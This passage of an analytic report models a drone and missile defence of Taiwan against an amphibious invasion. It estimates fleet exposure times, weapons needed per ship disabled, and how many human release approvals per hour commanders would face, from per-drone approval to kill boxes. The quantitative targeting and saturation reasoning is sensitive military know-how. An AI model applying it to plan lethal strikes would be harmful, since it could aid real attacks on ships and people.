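Near the shore, the small beaches limit each wave to about 20 landing craft. If a wave started its final run every half hour (an assumed interval), 40 craft would pass in an hour. But the defenders would face each wave's 20 craft for 11 minutes, a pace of about 110 an hour, and then have a 19-minute pause. The pace during a wave would be about 74 an hour if the craft travelled at 10 knots and about 148 at 20 knots.

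Landings on several beaches at once would multiply the national total. The August 2025 exercise covered about 360 km of coast, roughly the distance between Taipei and Kaohsiung. If one wave headed for each of five beaches, 100 landing craft would be on their final run at the same time. Each local team would still face about 20, but a headquarters that kept the approvals for itself would have to handle all 100.

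### Why the weather window does not set the peak

A short weather window mainly restricts the invader, rather than forcing the defender to decide faster. It limits when China can start and how many trips its ships can make before the sea gets rough. A fleet would take about 1.4 hours to cross the outer layer at 15 knots whether it had three calm days or thirty. The peak decision rate depends on that exposure time and on how many vessels arrive together. Bad weather ahead might persuade China to send more ships in the first crossing, which would raise the peak.

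The invasion as a whole would take days. David Ochmanek, a RAND researcher and former Pentagon official, estimated in 2022 that American and allied forces "may have as few as a week to 10 days" to defeat it or accept the result, according to The War Zone's *Massive Drone Swarm Over Strait Decisive In Taiwan Conflict Wargames*. This is the short end of a range, not a forecast of how long the war would last.

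During that week, the same ships would have to cross again and again. A round trip at 15 knots takes about 12 hours of sailing, and another 12 hours for loading and unloading (an assumption) would make one trip a day. Suppose 100 ships start, China sends no replacements, and the defender stops a third of them on every outward crossing:

| Day | Ships crossing | Ships stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 33 |
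| 2 | 67 | 22 |
| 3 | 44 | 15 |
| 4 | 30 | 10 |
| 5 | 20 | 7 |
| 6 | 13 | 4 |
| 7 | 9 | 3 |

Over the week, the defenders would face about 280 outward crossings by 100 ships, an average of fewer than two an hour. Repeat trips nearly triple the total work but spread it over seven days, with hours between crossings to assess damage and move the launch teams. If all 100 ships arrived together on the first day, however, they would pass through the outer layer in 1.4 hours, or about 70 an hour. Dividing all the targets by the length of the campaign would miss that peak, while applying the peak to the whole week would greatly overstate the burden.

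The first days would also decide most of the result. With room for 19,000 troops on the first crossing, this fleet would land about 27,000 in three days and 36,000 in seven. Bad weather that stopped the crossings after three days would therefore keep out fewer new troops than one might expect, though those already ashore would still run short of supplies. China could also replace lost ships with merchant ships, in which case later crossings might be as large as the first, but the daily peak would be no higher.

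### Buying time with mines and attacks in port

Mines are the defender's best way to lengthen exposure time. In *Mine Countermeasure Operations in a Cross-Strait Island Landing Campaign*, an article translated from a Chinese shipbuilding magazine, Tian (2024) accepts that even a very thin minefield could have this effect. Minesweepers clear channels for the fleet slowly and are easy to hit, and damaged ships could collide with others or sink and block a channel.

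If mines slowed a vessel from 15 knots to 5, it would take 3.8 hours to cross the middle layer instead of 1.3. If 100 vessels had to pass through a single channel in line, 500 metres apart, the last would enter more than five hours after the first. The defenders would then have about nine hours to deal with the group, instead of the 1.3 hours they would have if it crossed side by side at 15 knots. The speed and spacing are assumptions, and China would try to open more than one channel, but mines reduce the peak by slowing each vessel and making the vessels queue.

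The defender would first have to lay the mines, and China would try hard to prevent it. Tian considers stopping the minelaying much better than clearing mines afterwards, and proposes strikes on factories, depots, transport routes and any ship or aircraft that could lay them. Goldstein also expects minelayers to be among the first targets. Taiwan's new fast minelayers can carry 72 to 144 mines each, according to Tian, but their top speed is only 14 knots.

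How many mines Taiwan could lay in time depends on how much warning it gets, and estimates vary widely. Goldstein expects only hours and thinks Taiwan would struggle to mine its harbours. He cites Cancian and colleagues, who estimate two to four weeks, and John Culver, who estimates a year or more because he thinks China could not hide the mobilisation for such a large war. Taiwan could lay dense minefields off its likely landing beaches if it had weeks of warning, but with only hours it would have to rely on drones to lay lighter mines under fire. It does not yet have such mines.

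Taiwan could also try to attack the fleet before it sails. A ship that spends 12 hours loading is stationary for far longer than it would take to cross the outer layer. The concept's long-range drones could cross the strait, and Tian cites Taiwanese media reports of plans to mine the approaches to the Chinese ports of Xiamen and Mawei from nearby islands that Taiwan holds.

But China's land-based air defences protect ships in port, and only the longest-range of these defences reach the outer layer. Wang, Bernardo and colleagues also warn that China could load its civilian ships in many small commercial ports, where military activity is harder to tell from ordinary trade. An attack there would risk hitting dock workers and ships that have nothing to do with the invasion. Taiwan would be starting the war if it struck or mined those ports before China had fired, but if it waited for the first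 missiles, its launch teams would have to come out of hiding during the heaviest bombardment.

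## How many weapons it takes to stop one ship

In the formula for the decision rate, w is the number of weapons sent at each target. The most detailed public estimate for a drone defence of Taiwan works out at 40 long-range drones, or about six cruise missiles, for each ship disabled. Combat records support the missile figure fairly well, but there is much less evidence for the drone figure.

### From 150 weapons to ten ships

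The estimate comes from the example raid of 100 drones and 50 cruise missiles. Pettyjohn and Campbell assign four probabilities to each type of weapon and multiply them. The drone resembles the Geran, Russia's version of the Iranian Shahed-136. The missile is the American Harpoon, which they assume operates without satellite navigation or updates on the target's position.

| | Drone | Cruise missile |
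|---|---|---|
| The weapon works | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| It gets through the defences and hits a ship | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The ship is a new target, so the hit isn't wasted | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The hit disables or sinks the ship | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| All four together | 0.025 | 0.158 |
| Weapons fired | 100 | 50 |
| Ships disabled | 2.5 | 7.9 |
| Weapons per ship disabled | 40 | 6.3 |

The whole raid disables about ten ships, or one for every 14 or 15 weapons. The missiles make up a third of the weapons and do three-quarters of the damage. The ten-ship total adds the separate results for missiles and drones, so it leaves out any benefit from using them together. If the drones keep the defences busy while the missiles arrive, the raid should disable more than ten ships.

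The method comes from *A Question of Balance*, a RAND report by Shlapak and colleagues. They multiplied 50 antiship missiles by four factors (0.9, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.7) and estimated that the missiles would put about 11 Chinese ships out of action, or one for every 4.5 missiles. Pettyjohn and Campbell use the same factors except the third, which they lower to 0.5 without giving a reason. Shlapak and colleagues called their calculation back-of-the-envelope arithmetic and invited readers to change the numbers.

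### Halving and doubling the factors

Because the four factors multiply, halving any one of them doubles the number of weapons needed. They differ in how much they can improve, since a probability can't exceed 1.

| Factor changed | Drones per ship: halved | Doubled | Perfect | Missiles per ship: halved | Doubled | Perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon works | 80 | 20 | 20 | 12.7 | impossible | 5.7 |
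| Gets through and hits | 80 | 20 | 20 | 12.7 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Hits a new target | 80 | 20 | 20 | 12.7 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Hit disables | 80 | 20 | 8 | 12.7 | impossible | 4.4 |

For drones, the largest gain would come from raising the chance that a hit disables the ship. If every hit did, eight drones would be enough. A heavier warhead would help, but a drone that carries more weight over the same distance is bigger and more expensive, so Taiwan could buy fewer. For missiles, the largest gains would come from getting past the defences and from spreading the hits over more ships.

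Small errors in the estimates also change the result a lot. The real number is 156 drones per ship if each of the four drone factors is 0.1 too high, and 15 if each is 0.1 too low. Errors of that size are plausible because nobody has fired a hundred Gerans at a defended fleet.

The third factor seems to discard too many drone hits. In the example, 25 drones hit something, and Pettyjohn and Campbell discard half of those hits as wasted. But if only one hit in five disables a ship, most ships that take a hit are still working, and a second hit on them is useful. Shlapak and colleagues defined the factor as the chance of hitting a ship that is not already out of action. On that definition, if the 25 hits fell at random on 15 ships, they would disable about 4.3 of them, or one for every 23 drones. Real hits would probably be more clustered than random ones, because drones coming from the same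 direction reach the same ships first.

### Hit rates in past missile attacks

*An Analysis of the Historical Effectiveness of Anti-Ship Cruise Missiles* (Schulte, 1994) compiles every known combat use of these missiles from 1967 to the early 1990s. Schulte sorted the targets by whether they could defend themselves and whether they did. His data cover missiles fired and missiles that hit, so the hit rates correspond to the product of the first two factors. The last column combines each rate with Pettyjohn and Campbell's other two factors for missiles.

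| Target | Share of missiles that hit | Missiles per ship disabled |
|---|---|---|
| No defences | 91% | 3 |
| Had defences but didn't use them | 68% | 4 |
| Defended itself, after 1982 | 45% | 6 |
| Defended itself, whole period | 26% | 11 |

Pettyjohn and Campbell's first two factors for missiles, 0.9 and 0.5, also multiply to 45 percent. Their estimate matches the more recent record for ships that fought back, though that record comes from only a few clashes.

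The average for defended ships combines very different results. In two battles of the 1973 Arab-Israeli War, at Latakia and Baltim, Syrian and Egyptian boats fired 24 Styx missiles at Israeli boats, and all of them missed. The Israelis fired 23 Gabriel missiles, and 12 hit. Schulte counts both sides as defended. At Latakia, the Israelis fooled the Styx missiles with chaff, clouds of metal strips that produce false radar echoes. Schulte found that this kind of deception defeated the salvo every time an alert crew used it, but he could confirm only one case of a ship shooting down a missile.

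Deception is therefore a serious problem for the long-range drones. Most Ukrainian drones that guide themselves use cameras and image recognition, which Pettyjohn and Campbell doubt would work over open water. They want Taiwan's drones to carry a small radar that locks on to any ship. China could use chaff, jammers and radar reflectors against that radar, and Chinese crews would be expecting an attack. Both seekers and decoys have improved since 1973, and public evidence doesn't show which has improved more.

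More recent hit rates are lower still. An update of Schulte's work from the Center for Maritime Strategy, an American think tank, covers attacks on shipping in the Red Sea between November 2023 and March 2024. Accounts put the number of merchant ships attacked with missiles at 40 to 70, of which two were hit and one sank. No ship that defended itself was hit. Even if every attack involved only one missile, the same arithmetic would give 57 to 100 missiles for each ship disabled.

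That is a poor forecast for the strait, because the Houthis, the Yemeni movement behind the attacks, were firing at scattered ships over a large area while American and allied warships shot down many of their weapons. Taiwan would be firing larger salvos at a crowded fleet close to its own coast. The update also warns that the data are too limited for firm conclusions. But the Red Sea campaign does show that a well-protected ship can survive a long series of small attacks, which are all Taiwan could manage if the bombardment had scattered its launch teams.

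### What a hit does

The missile's fourth factor, a 70 percent chance that a hit disables the ship, looks cautious. Schulte found that an average of 1.2 hits put a ship out of action and 1.8 sank it. Shlapak and colleagues reviewed most or perhaps all of the known cases of an antiship missile hitting a warship, and found none where the ship could still fight. Repairs took from hours to months.

But most of the ships Schulte studied were small, and he warns against applying his results to warships above 7,000 tons. China's largest amphibious ships are well above that. Sinking a ship is also harder than disabling it. According to DRAS, an Indian defence research site, navies and other forces fired 234 antiship missiles between 1967 and 2008. Of these, 125 hit and sank 33 ships, about one ship for every four hits.

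The Falklands War shows that simple weapons can sink ships but often fail. Argentina had five air-launched Exocet missiles and sank two ships with them. Its aircraft did most of their damage with unguided bombs, which sank four ships and damaged ten. Many other bombs hit without exploding because their fuses were set for a higher drop and had no time to arm. In the calculation, these count as weapons that got through but didn't work. Shlapak and colleagues think that correct fuses might have changed the result of the war.

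Shlapak and colleagues infer from the Falklands that one bomb of 1,000 to 2,000 pounds (450 to 900 kg) would severely damage a warship and two would probably destroy it. The long-range drone's warhead weighs only 50 to 100 kg, so to stop a large ship the drone has to hit something fragile, such as a radar or the bridge. A factor of 0.2 is therefore plausible for a large ship.

Goldstein describes the small boats in his scenario as easily sunk if hit. If every hit disabled a boat and the other factors stayed the same, Taiwan would need eight drones per boat instead of 40. But the number of targets in his scenario grows more than fivefold, so the total number of drones needed would still rise.

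### Drones and drone boats

The Geran's long combat record is against stationary targets on land. A drone flying at 180 km/h (an assumed speed) would take 27 minutes to cover 80 km. A fleet sailing at 15 knots would travel about 12 km in that time, so the drone would have to search for the ships when it arrived. Pettyjohn and Campbell want a range of 300 km partly so that the drones can circle while they search.

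Gerans are also fairly easy to shoot down. Ukraine's Surveyor, a small interceptor drone that costs about $15,000, has destroyed thousands of them, according to Pettyjohn and Campbell. They recommend that Taiwan buy similar interceptors, but China could put such interceptors on its ships too. They also cite a report of American aircraft shooting down Houthi drones with laser-guided rockets, which cost $15,000 to $20,000 each. A fleet that can use weapons this cheap against drones would save its expensive missiles for the Harpoons, so the drones would do less to help the Harpoons get through.

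Drone boats have a better record than aerial drones against ships. Ukraine has used them to sink large Russian warships in the Black Sea. They carry a heavier charge, which explodes at the waterline and lets in the sea, so their hits are far more likely to disable a ship.

The Black Sea sinkings are public, but they don't give a hit rate because there is no reliable count of the boats that Russian crews destroyed or that broke down on the way. Russia's ships also weren't crossing in a large convoy with aircraft overhead. If a drone boat is as unreliable as the Geran and as easy to stop, but disables a ship with 70 percent of its hits, like a cruise missile, Taiwan would need about 11 boats per ship. All of those inputs are assumptions, and the result mainly shows how far a larger warhead could reduce the number of weapons needed.

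### Why the first weapons achieve least

The hundredth drone is not as useful as the first, although multiplying four fixed probabilities implies that it is. The best-known way to show this is the salvo model of Wayne Hughes, a retired American navy captain who wrote on naval tactics and supervised Schulte's thesis. Hughes treated missile combat as a series of pulses rather than a steady exchange of fire. The Center for Maritime Strategy says Schulte's data played an outsized role in Hughes's thinking.

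For one salvo, the model can be written as:

**ships disabled = (weapons on course to hit − weapons the defence stops) / hits needed to disable one ship**

The result can't fall below zero or exceed the number of ships present. The subtraction matters because a defence that stops 25 drones stops all of a small salvo but only a small part of a large one.

The table uses inputs chosen to fit Pettyjohn and Campbell's raid: half the drones work, the fleet can stop 25 drones in one raid, and it takes five hits to stop a ship, which corresponds to their factor of 0.2. The number of ships, ten, is also an assumption.

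| Drones launched | On course to hit | Get through | Ships disabled | Drones per ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 0 | 0 | no result |
| 100 | 50 | 25 | 5 | 20 |
| 150 | 75 | 50 | 10 | 15 |
| 300 | 150 | 125 | 10 | 30 |

In the model, the first 50 drones disable no ships and the next 50 disable five. All ten ships are out of action by 150 drones, so any beyond that are wasted. The number of drones used per disabled ship therefore falls and then rises as the raid grows. A raid of 100 drones is twice as effective here as in Pettyjohn and Campbell's estimate because the model assumes that hits spread evenly over the ships.

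A fleet's defence can fail if it is saturated, meaning that more weapons arrive at once than its radars and launchers can handle, or if it runs out of interceptors. CIMSEC's *How the Fleet Forgot to Fight, Pt. 2* quotes Rear Admiral Wayne Meyer, who led the development of Aegis, the American navy's main air-defence system: "Anything can be saturated. Aegis can be saturated."

The right attack depends on whether the fleet is limited by how many drones it can stop at once or by how many interceptors it carries. Suppose Taiwan sends 50 drones in two raids of 25, an hour apart. If the fleet can stop 25 at a time and has plenty of interceptors, both raids fail. If it has only 25 interceptors and uses one per drone, the first raid hits nothing but uses them all up, so the second meets no defence and disables five ships. Chinese warships could also reload in port between crossings, and Taiwan would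 then have to use up their interceptors again the next day.

Saturation depends on weapons arriving together. If a person approved 100 drones one at a time over an hour, the fleet might shoot them down in small groups. So a commander has a tactical reason to release the raid as a whole, even if there is time to approve each drone separately.

The defender also needs a margin for bad luck. *Effective Salvo Attacks*, a 2006 paper that adds chance to the salvo model, separates the average loss a salvo inflicts from the probability that it eliminates its target. The difference is large for drones. If Taiwan aimed them all at one ship, the factor for hitting a new target would no longer apply, and each drone would have a 5 percent chance of disabling the ship. Twenty drones would average one disabling hit, but they would fail to disable the ship 36 percent of the time. A 90 percent chance of success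 would take 45 drones or about six cruise missiles. These numbers are close to Pettyjohn and Campbell's 40 and 6.3, so their figures are reasonable for planning even if one of the factors behind them is too low.

Human performance on both sides affects the result. Station HYPO, a naval history blog, notes that users of the salvo equations can account for poor human performance and badly used radar. Schulte's hit rates suggest how much this matters, since ships that could have defended themselves but didn't were more than twice as likely to be hit as ships that did. A Chinese crew that had been fighting off drones all night might fail to defend its ship, but it would be unwise for Taiwan to plan on that.

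### Two things the calculation leaves out

Pettyjohn and Campbell's four factors cover only what happens from launch until a ship is disabled. They don't account for the weapons Taiwan would lose before launch, or for those that would hit ships it didn't need to hit.

After the opening bombardment, Chinese aircraft would keep hunting for launchers. Pettyjohn and Campbell cite an estimate of at least 100 fighter sorties every two hours. No one knows how much of Taiwan's stock would survive. Shlapak and colleagues assumed in one example that half of Taiwan's missile boats would get to sea and fire. If half the drones survived, Taiwan would need 80 to launch 40.

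Shlapak and colleagues accept that the losses in the outer layer would be a mix of transports, warships, support ships and perhaps decoys. If there are two decoys or bystanders for every target, as assumed earlier, and the drones are spread evenly across all three, only a third of the drones would go to targets. Disabling one target would then take 120 drones instead of 40. If half the stock is also lost on the ground, Taiwan must own 240 drones per target. Both adjustments are assumptions, but leaving them out would mean assuming that China destroys no drones in storage and sends no decoys.

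### What the defence would need

The following totals are what Taiwan would need to disable every vessel once, for each of the three fleet sizes used in the calculations. They exclude losses before launch and attacks on decoys.

| Vessels | Drones alone | Missiles alone | Mixed raids like the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,000 | about 630 | 10 raids: 1,000 drones, 500 missiles |
| 300 | 12,000 | about 1,900 | 29 raids: 2,900 drones, 1,450 missiles |
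| 1,000 | 40,000 | about 6,300 | 97 raids: 9,700 drones, 4,850 missiles |

Taiwan doesn't have to disable every vessel. By the same arithmetic, stopping a third of a 300-ship fleet on the first crossing would take 4,000 drones. Shlapak and colleagues set a higher goal of disabling about half of China's amphibious fleet on the first day. For a fleet of 100 ships, that would take 2,000 drones or about 320 missiles.

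These are long-range drones, which can reach the outer layer. Closer to shore, Taiwan would need fewer drones per vessel. Landing craft are smaller and lightly armed, so more drones would get through and each hit would be more likely to disable its target. Assuming that half the drones work, 80 percent of those get through, 80 percent of the hits are on new targets, and 40 percent of those disable a craft, Taiwan would need about eight drones per craft. At that rate, the planned salvo of 15 to 20 drones would disable about two craft.

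### What Taiwan has and has ordered

Taiwan's missiles are the best-documented part of its stock. Pettyjohn and Campbell list 400 Harpoons that the U.S. State Department approved for sale in 2020 with 100 coastal launchers, and another 64 for aircraft in 2022. Taiwan was also reportedly buying 232 more of its own Hsiung Feng antiship missiles in 2025. Together these total 696 missiles, not counting the Hsiung Fengs Taiwan already had. By Pettyjohn and Campbell's factors, the 696 would disable about 110 ships if Taiwan received all of them and lost none before launch.

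This is more than one might expect from a stockpile described as limited. It would be enough to disable every vessel in the smallest fleet, but only if the missiles hit the right ships. It also suggests that missiles would do most of the damage in the outer layer in the first years of a drone build-up. A Harpoon costs about $1.4 million, so disabling a ship with Harpoons costs about $8.9 million. Forty drones would be cheaper if each cost less than about $220,000.

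The drone stock is harder to estimate. Taiwan's military wants 200,000 attack drones, more than 1,400 coastal surveillance drones and 1,320 one-way attack boats, according to Eurasia Review's *Taiwan To Acquire, Develop Drones To Strengthen Defense, Boost Exports*. That is far more than it has now, but the list doesn't divide the attack drones by range. Taiwan would need only 6 percent of them to be long-range to have the 12,000 required against a fleet of 300 ships. But if nearly all of them are small drones that fly 5 or 10 km, it would have more than enough for the beaches and almost none for the outer layer.

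Some evidence suggests that the drones would be mostly small ones. Pettyjohn and Campbell found that Taiwan's planned strike drones were mainly short-range weapons for attacking soldiers and armoured vehicles, and that training focused on basic small-drone flying. Most of Taiwan's drone boats also lack the range their concept calls for. The exception they mention, the Sea Shark 800, can travel about 600 km, less than the 750 km they want but far enough to reach the fleet. At 11 boats per ship, the planned 1,320 boats would disable about 120 ships, more than the 696 missiles would.

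Production has grown faster than Pettyjohn and Campbell's estimate of 8,000 to 10,000 drones a year would suggest. Eurasia Review reports that Taiwan exported about 210,000 drones in the first seven months of 2026, for $237.6 million. The average price of about $1,100 is consistent with small drones but too low for aircraft that carry 50 kg of explosive for 300 km. The exported drones are no longer in Taiwan, but the factories, workers and suppliers that produced them could turn to military orders.

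### The budget dispute

Funding for the military drones became a political fight in 2026. The cabinet had proposed a special defence budget of NT$1.25 trillion (about $39 billion) over eight years. The legislature passed an opposition version capped at NT$780 billion (Chuang, 2026, *Taiwan expands drone defense plans as lawmakers boost funding support*). In May the legislature removed the items that would have supported domestic industry and left only arms purchases (Liao, 2026, *Taiwan revives NT$210 billion drone procurement plan amid industry hopes and concerns*), but Pettyjohn and Campbell had recommended more money for drones made in Taiwan.

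In June the cabinet tried again with a separate bill for domestic drones, worth NT$210 billion over six years, which Focus Taiwan's *Cabinet proposes US$6.6 billion special budget for domestic drones* (2026) describes as a replacement for the lost funds. On 27 August the legislature passed a drone bill with a cap of NT$240 billion ($7.56 billion), but it was again the opposition's version, not the cabinet's. The government can spend more if lawmakers agree, according to Focus Taiwan's *Legislature passes drone procurement bill with US$7.56 billion spending cap* (2026). Four days later, Chuang (2026) described the procurement plan as uncertain in *Taiwan drone bill dispute leaves NT$240 billion procurement plan in limbo*.

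The cap is large enough to buy a useful long-range force. At an assumed $100,000 each, 12,000 long-range drones would cost $1.2 billion, about a sixth of the cap. Spending the whole cap on 200,000 attack drones would allow at most $38,000 each and leave nothing for boats or surveillance drones. Taiwan can afford many cheap drones and thousands of expensive ones, but a spending cap passed in August 2026 does not put any of them in storage by 2027.

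### Doubts about the drones

Some analysts doubt that even a full stockpile would change much. Focus Taiwan's *Drones unlikely to offer Taiwan asymmetric edge over China* (2026) reports an Australian security expert's view that drones are unlikely to alter the military balance across the strait fundamentally, despite their prominence in recent wars. Pettyjohn and Campbell's numbers partly support this. A hundred long-range drones without missiles disable two or three ships, and they concede that a mixed raid would remove only a small fraction of the fleet.

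The doubts are strongest for the outer layer, where drones have to find moving ships, get past warships and do serious damage with a small warhead. No war has tested drones in those conditions. The doubts are weaker for the last few kilometres, where the targets are in sight and lightly defended, and for drone boats, which have already sunk warships. They also apply less when drones are part of a larger defence, because drones can help stop a landing by using up interceptors or pushing ships towards mines, even if they disable few ships themselves.

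Weak drones raise the number of weapons needed per ship, but not the maximum number of releases to approve, because a defender cannot release more weapons than it has. With 696 missiles and 4,000 long-range drones, Taiwanese commanders could make at most 696 decisions to release a missile and 4,000 to release a drone in the whole war. If it took 80 drones to disable a ship instead of 40, the drones would disable 50 ships instead of 100, but the maximum would still be 4,000 decisions. This limit doesn't apply to decisions not to fire, since a commander can examine and reject any number of decoys and fishing boats without using up a weapon.

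## How many decisions per hour the defence needs

To stop 300 ships with drones, Taiwan's commanders would have to give about 4,000 approvals an hour if each drone needed its own. With the same ships, drones and time, they would give 100 an hour if each approval covered one ship, and if they declared a kill box, one approval could cover the whole crossing.

These results come from the formula D = (N × w) / (c × T). Its inputs are estimates or assumptions, so the results show how D depends on them and do not forecast a war.

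### The middle case, step by step

The middle case has 300 ships (N), and Taiwan sends 40 long-range drones at each (w). The fleet stays within reach for three hours (T), about as long as a ship takes to sail the last 80 km at 15 knots. This assumes that the ships cross together and that the drones can attack them throughout that distance, both beyond the outer layer and inside it.

Taiwan would then launch 300 × 40 = 12,000 drones in three hours. The number of approvals depends on how many of those drones each one covers (c):

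| One approval covers | Approvals in all | Approvals per hour | One every |
|---|---|---|---|
| One drone | 12,000 | 4,000 | 0.9 seconds |
| A salvo of 20 drones | 600 | 200 | 18 seconds |
| All 40 drones sent at one ship | 300 | 100 | 36 seconds |
| A raid of 100 drones | 120 | 40 | 90 seconds |
| A mixed raid of 100 drones and 50 missiles | 29 | about 10 | 6 minutes |
| A kill box | one or a few | one or a few in all | – |

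The mixed raid lowers the rate because one approval covers 150 weapons and because missiles do more damage than drones. Each raid disables about ten ships, so 4,350 weapons can replace 12,000 drones. Even if a person approved each weapon separately, the rate would be 1,450 approvals an hour instead of 4,000.

Twenty-nine such raids would use 1,450 missiles, and Taiwan may not have that many. The 696 on its published order lists would supply 13 full raids, which would disable about 135 ships. Stopping the other 165 with drones alone would take 66 raids of 100 drones each. The total would be 79 raids, or about 26 approvals an hour.

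Pettyjohn and Campbell propose kill boxes for the outer layer, but a commander doesn't have to leave one open for the whole crossing. Assuming four boxes and approvals that expire after half an hour, the commander would give 24 approvals in three hours, or eight an hour. That is close to the rate for mixed raids, and it would give the commander a regular chance to stop.

### Smaller and larger fleets

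The same calculation for the other two fleet sizes gives these hourly rates:

| One approval covers | 100 ships | 300 ships | 1,000 ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| One drone | 1,333 | 4,000 | 13,333 |
| A salvo of 20 drones | 67 | 200 | 667 |
| One ship | 33 | 100 | 333 |
| A mixed raid | 3 | 10 | 32 |
| A kill box | one or a few in all | one or a few in all | one or a few in all |

The column for 100 ships also applies to a defender who faces 300 ships and tries to stop only 100 of them on the first crossing, provided the weapons go to those 100.

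The largest drone figure is too high because a force of 1,000 vessels would include many small boats. Suppose 700 were boats that needed eight drones each, as estimated earlier, and the other 300 were ships that needed 40 each. Taiwan would launch 17,600 drones instead of 40,000, or about 5,900 an hour. If people approved attacks by ship rather than by drone, they would still make 333 decisions an hour, because a small boat takes as many approvals as a large ship.

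Adding those 700 boats to a fleet of 300 ships would therefore more than triple the ship-by-ship rate but raise the drone-by-drone rate by less than half. But Goldstein argues that China could use so many different kinds of vessel only if it believed its first troops could hold a beachhead without heavy armour.

### Why one approval per drone makes little sense

Pettyjohn and Campbell want the drones in a salvo to arrive simultaneously or in quick succession, but approving each drone as it leaves would spread them out. Assuming each approval took five seconds, a salvo of 20 would take 100 seconds to release, which might still count as quick succession. A raid of 100 drones would take more than eight minutes, and at 180 km/h the first drone would be about 25 km ahead of the last.

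A commander could avoid the delay by approving the drones one at a time and then launching them together. But all 20 drones in a salvo are going to the same place for the same reason, and the commander has the same information about each, so a good reason to refuse one would nearly always be a good reason to refuse them all. The exception is wanting to save drones, which the commander could do by choosing a smaller salvo.

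Drones that start from different places also have to launch at different times to arrive together. At 180 km/h, a drone flying an indirect route of 200 km would need about 67 minutes and one only 80 km away would need 27, so the first would have to leave 40 minutes earlier. If the commander refused the later launches, the drones already in the air would arrive as a weaker salvo. A single approval before the first launch avoids this, though the fleet could sail more than 18 km between that approval and the last launch.

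For these reasons, 4,000 approvals an hour is the least realistic figure in the table for the middle case. It comes closer to a real burden if people approve each strike at the end of the flight instead of at launch. The drones in the outer layer would pick their own ships, so 20 drones from one salvo might find several warships, a decoy and a trawler. A person who had to look at each drone's picture before it struck would be deciding about something different each time.

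Pettyjohn and Campbell estimate that half the drones would fail, so at most 6,000 of the 12,000 would send a picture. That is still up to 2,000 decisions an hour, and they would come in bursts. Assuming the 50 working drones from a raid of 100 reached the fleet within two minutes of each other, somebody would have to judge 25 pictures a minute. Judging them would require working links to the drones, which Pettyjohn and Campbell do not expect Taiwan to have.

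Approving attacks ship by ship would also be difficult in the outer layer. The commander would need a track on each ship and drones that attack only the ship they were sent to, and Pettyjohn and Campbell's plan relies on neither. The commander could approve a raid or a kill box knowing only roughly where the fleet is. Ship-by-ship approval suits the waters near the coast, where soldiers can see the landing craft.

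### The last 5 km

About 20 landing craft in each wave would cross the last 5 km in roughly ten minutes, so the defenders at each beach would face two craft a minute. If we assume they launched 15 to 20 drones at each craft, the salvo size proposed for the middle layer, they would launch 30 to 40 drones a minute.

Fewer would probably be enough. The earlier estimate was about eight drones per landing craft, or 16 a minute for the whole wave. Each salvo of 16 could then go to two craft, and ten salvos, launched one a minute, would cover the wave.

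| One approval covers | One beach | Five beaches at once |
|---|---|---|
| One drone, with 15 to 20 per craft | 30–40 a minute | 150–200 a minute |
| One drone, with 8 per craft | 16 a minute | 80 a minute |
| A salvo of 16 at two craft | 1 a minute | 5 a minute |
| One landing craft | 2 a minute | 10 a minute |
| A whole wave | 1 per wave | 5 per set of waves |

The rate of 40 drones a minute equals 2,400 an hour, more than half the rate in the middle case, but it lasts only ten minutes and covers at most 400 drones. A wave of only hovercraft at top speed would be much harder to handle, because it would cross in 2.7 minutes and the defenders would face more than seven craft a minute.

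Approving each drone separately makes more sense here than far out at sea. The soldier approves the attack by marking the craft in the drone's video, so approval adds no step. The harder problem is keeping several teams from choosing the same craft. A headquarters could assign each craft to a team, which would add two decisions a minute at each beach, or it could assign each team a stretch of water beforehand.

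The defenders would also have more than ten minutes if they kept attacking after the craft landed. Pettyjohn and Campbell cite RAND's assumption that a landing craft takes an hour to unload. With that hour added, a wave of 20 craft would be within reach for about 70 minutes, so approving one attack on each would require about 17 decisions an hour. However, some troops would already be ashore by the time of the later attacks.

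New waves would arrive during that hour. With a wave every half hour, as assumed earlier, 40 craft would reach each beach every hour, and the defenders would have to approve attacks at that pace for as long as the landing continued. Congestion might give them more time. Pettyjohn and Campbell note that landing craft at Normandy had to wait offshore when the beaches were too crowded, and craft waiting off Taiwan would be within reach of short-range weapons.

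### Decisions other than release

Approving a launch is only one step in the kill chain. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, describes exercises in which American soldiers practised the whole sequence. Between locating the targets and firing, the soldiers filtered out those they could not lawfully attack, ranked the rest and assigned them to firing units.

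The table applies a shorter version of this sequence to the middle case, with one release approval per ship. Two decoys or bystanders for every target, as assumed earlier, gives 900 contacts.

| Decision | Basis | Number | Per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this contact a target? | 900 contacts | 900 | 300 |
| Which weapons should go to it? | one per target | 300 | 100 |
| Release them? | one per target | 300 | 100 |
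| Call off the attack? | one target in ten (assumed) | 30 | 10 |
| Is the ship out of action? | one per target | 300 | 100 |
| Attack it again? | ships that survive 40 drones | 39 | 13 |
| All decisions | | 1,869 | about 620 |

The 39 repeat attacks on each ship follow from the earlier 5 percent chance that a drone disables the ship it is aimed at. At that rate, 13 percent of ships would still be working after 40 drones had been aimed at each one.

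About a sixth of the decisions are release approvals, and nearly half are identifications, which settle whether a contact is a target. Approving each raid as a whole would cut the release approvals from 100 to ten, but people would still have to make the 300 identifications if the commander wanted to spare trawlers. They could skip the identifications only if the weapons were allowed to attack any ship in the area, or if machines sorted the contacts without human input.

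The table leaves out the decisions involved in holding fire. Somebody has to decide when to use scarce surface-to-air missiles to cover the launch teams, and whether to wait for a better moment. One such decision could hold back or release a hundred drones.

Checking the damage more often would save drones but add decisions. Suppose Taiwan attacked in four rounds, sending 20 drones at each ship still working and checking the damage after each round. With the same probabilities, 108 of the 300 ships would still be working after the first round, 39 after the second, 14 after the third and about five after the fourth. Taiwan would use about 9,200 drones instead of 12,000 and would disable more ships.

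The four rounds would need about 460 release approvals and as many damage checks, or a little over 300 decisions an hour. Sending all 40 drones at once and checking each ship afterwards would need 200 an hour. Four rounds would just fit in the time available, because a drone takes about 27 minutes to fly 80 km and each round could take up to 45 minutes. Some of the damage checks would be wrong, because a mission kill can be hard to see.

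### What changes the result most

Doubling the ships or the drones per ship has the same effect in the formula as halving the time. But the inputs matter to different degrees because some are much less certain than others. The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the rest at their middle-case values.

| Input | Range | Approvals per hour, one per drone | Approvals per hour, one per ship |
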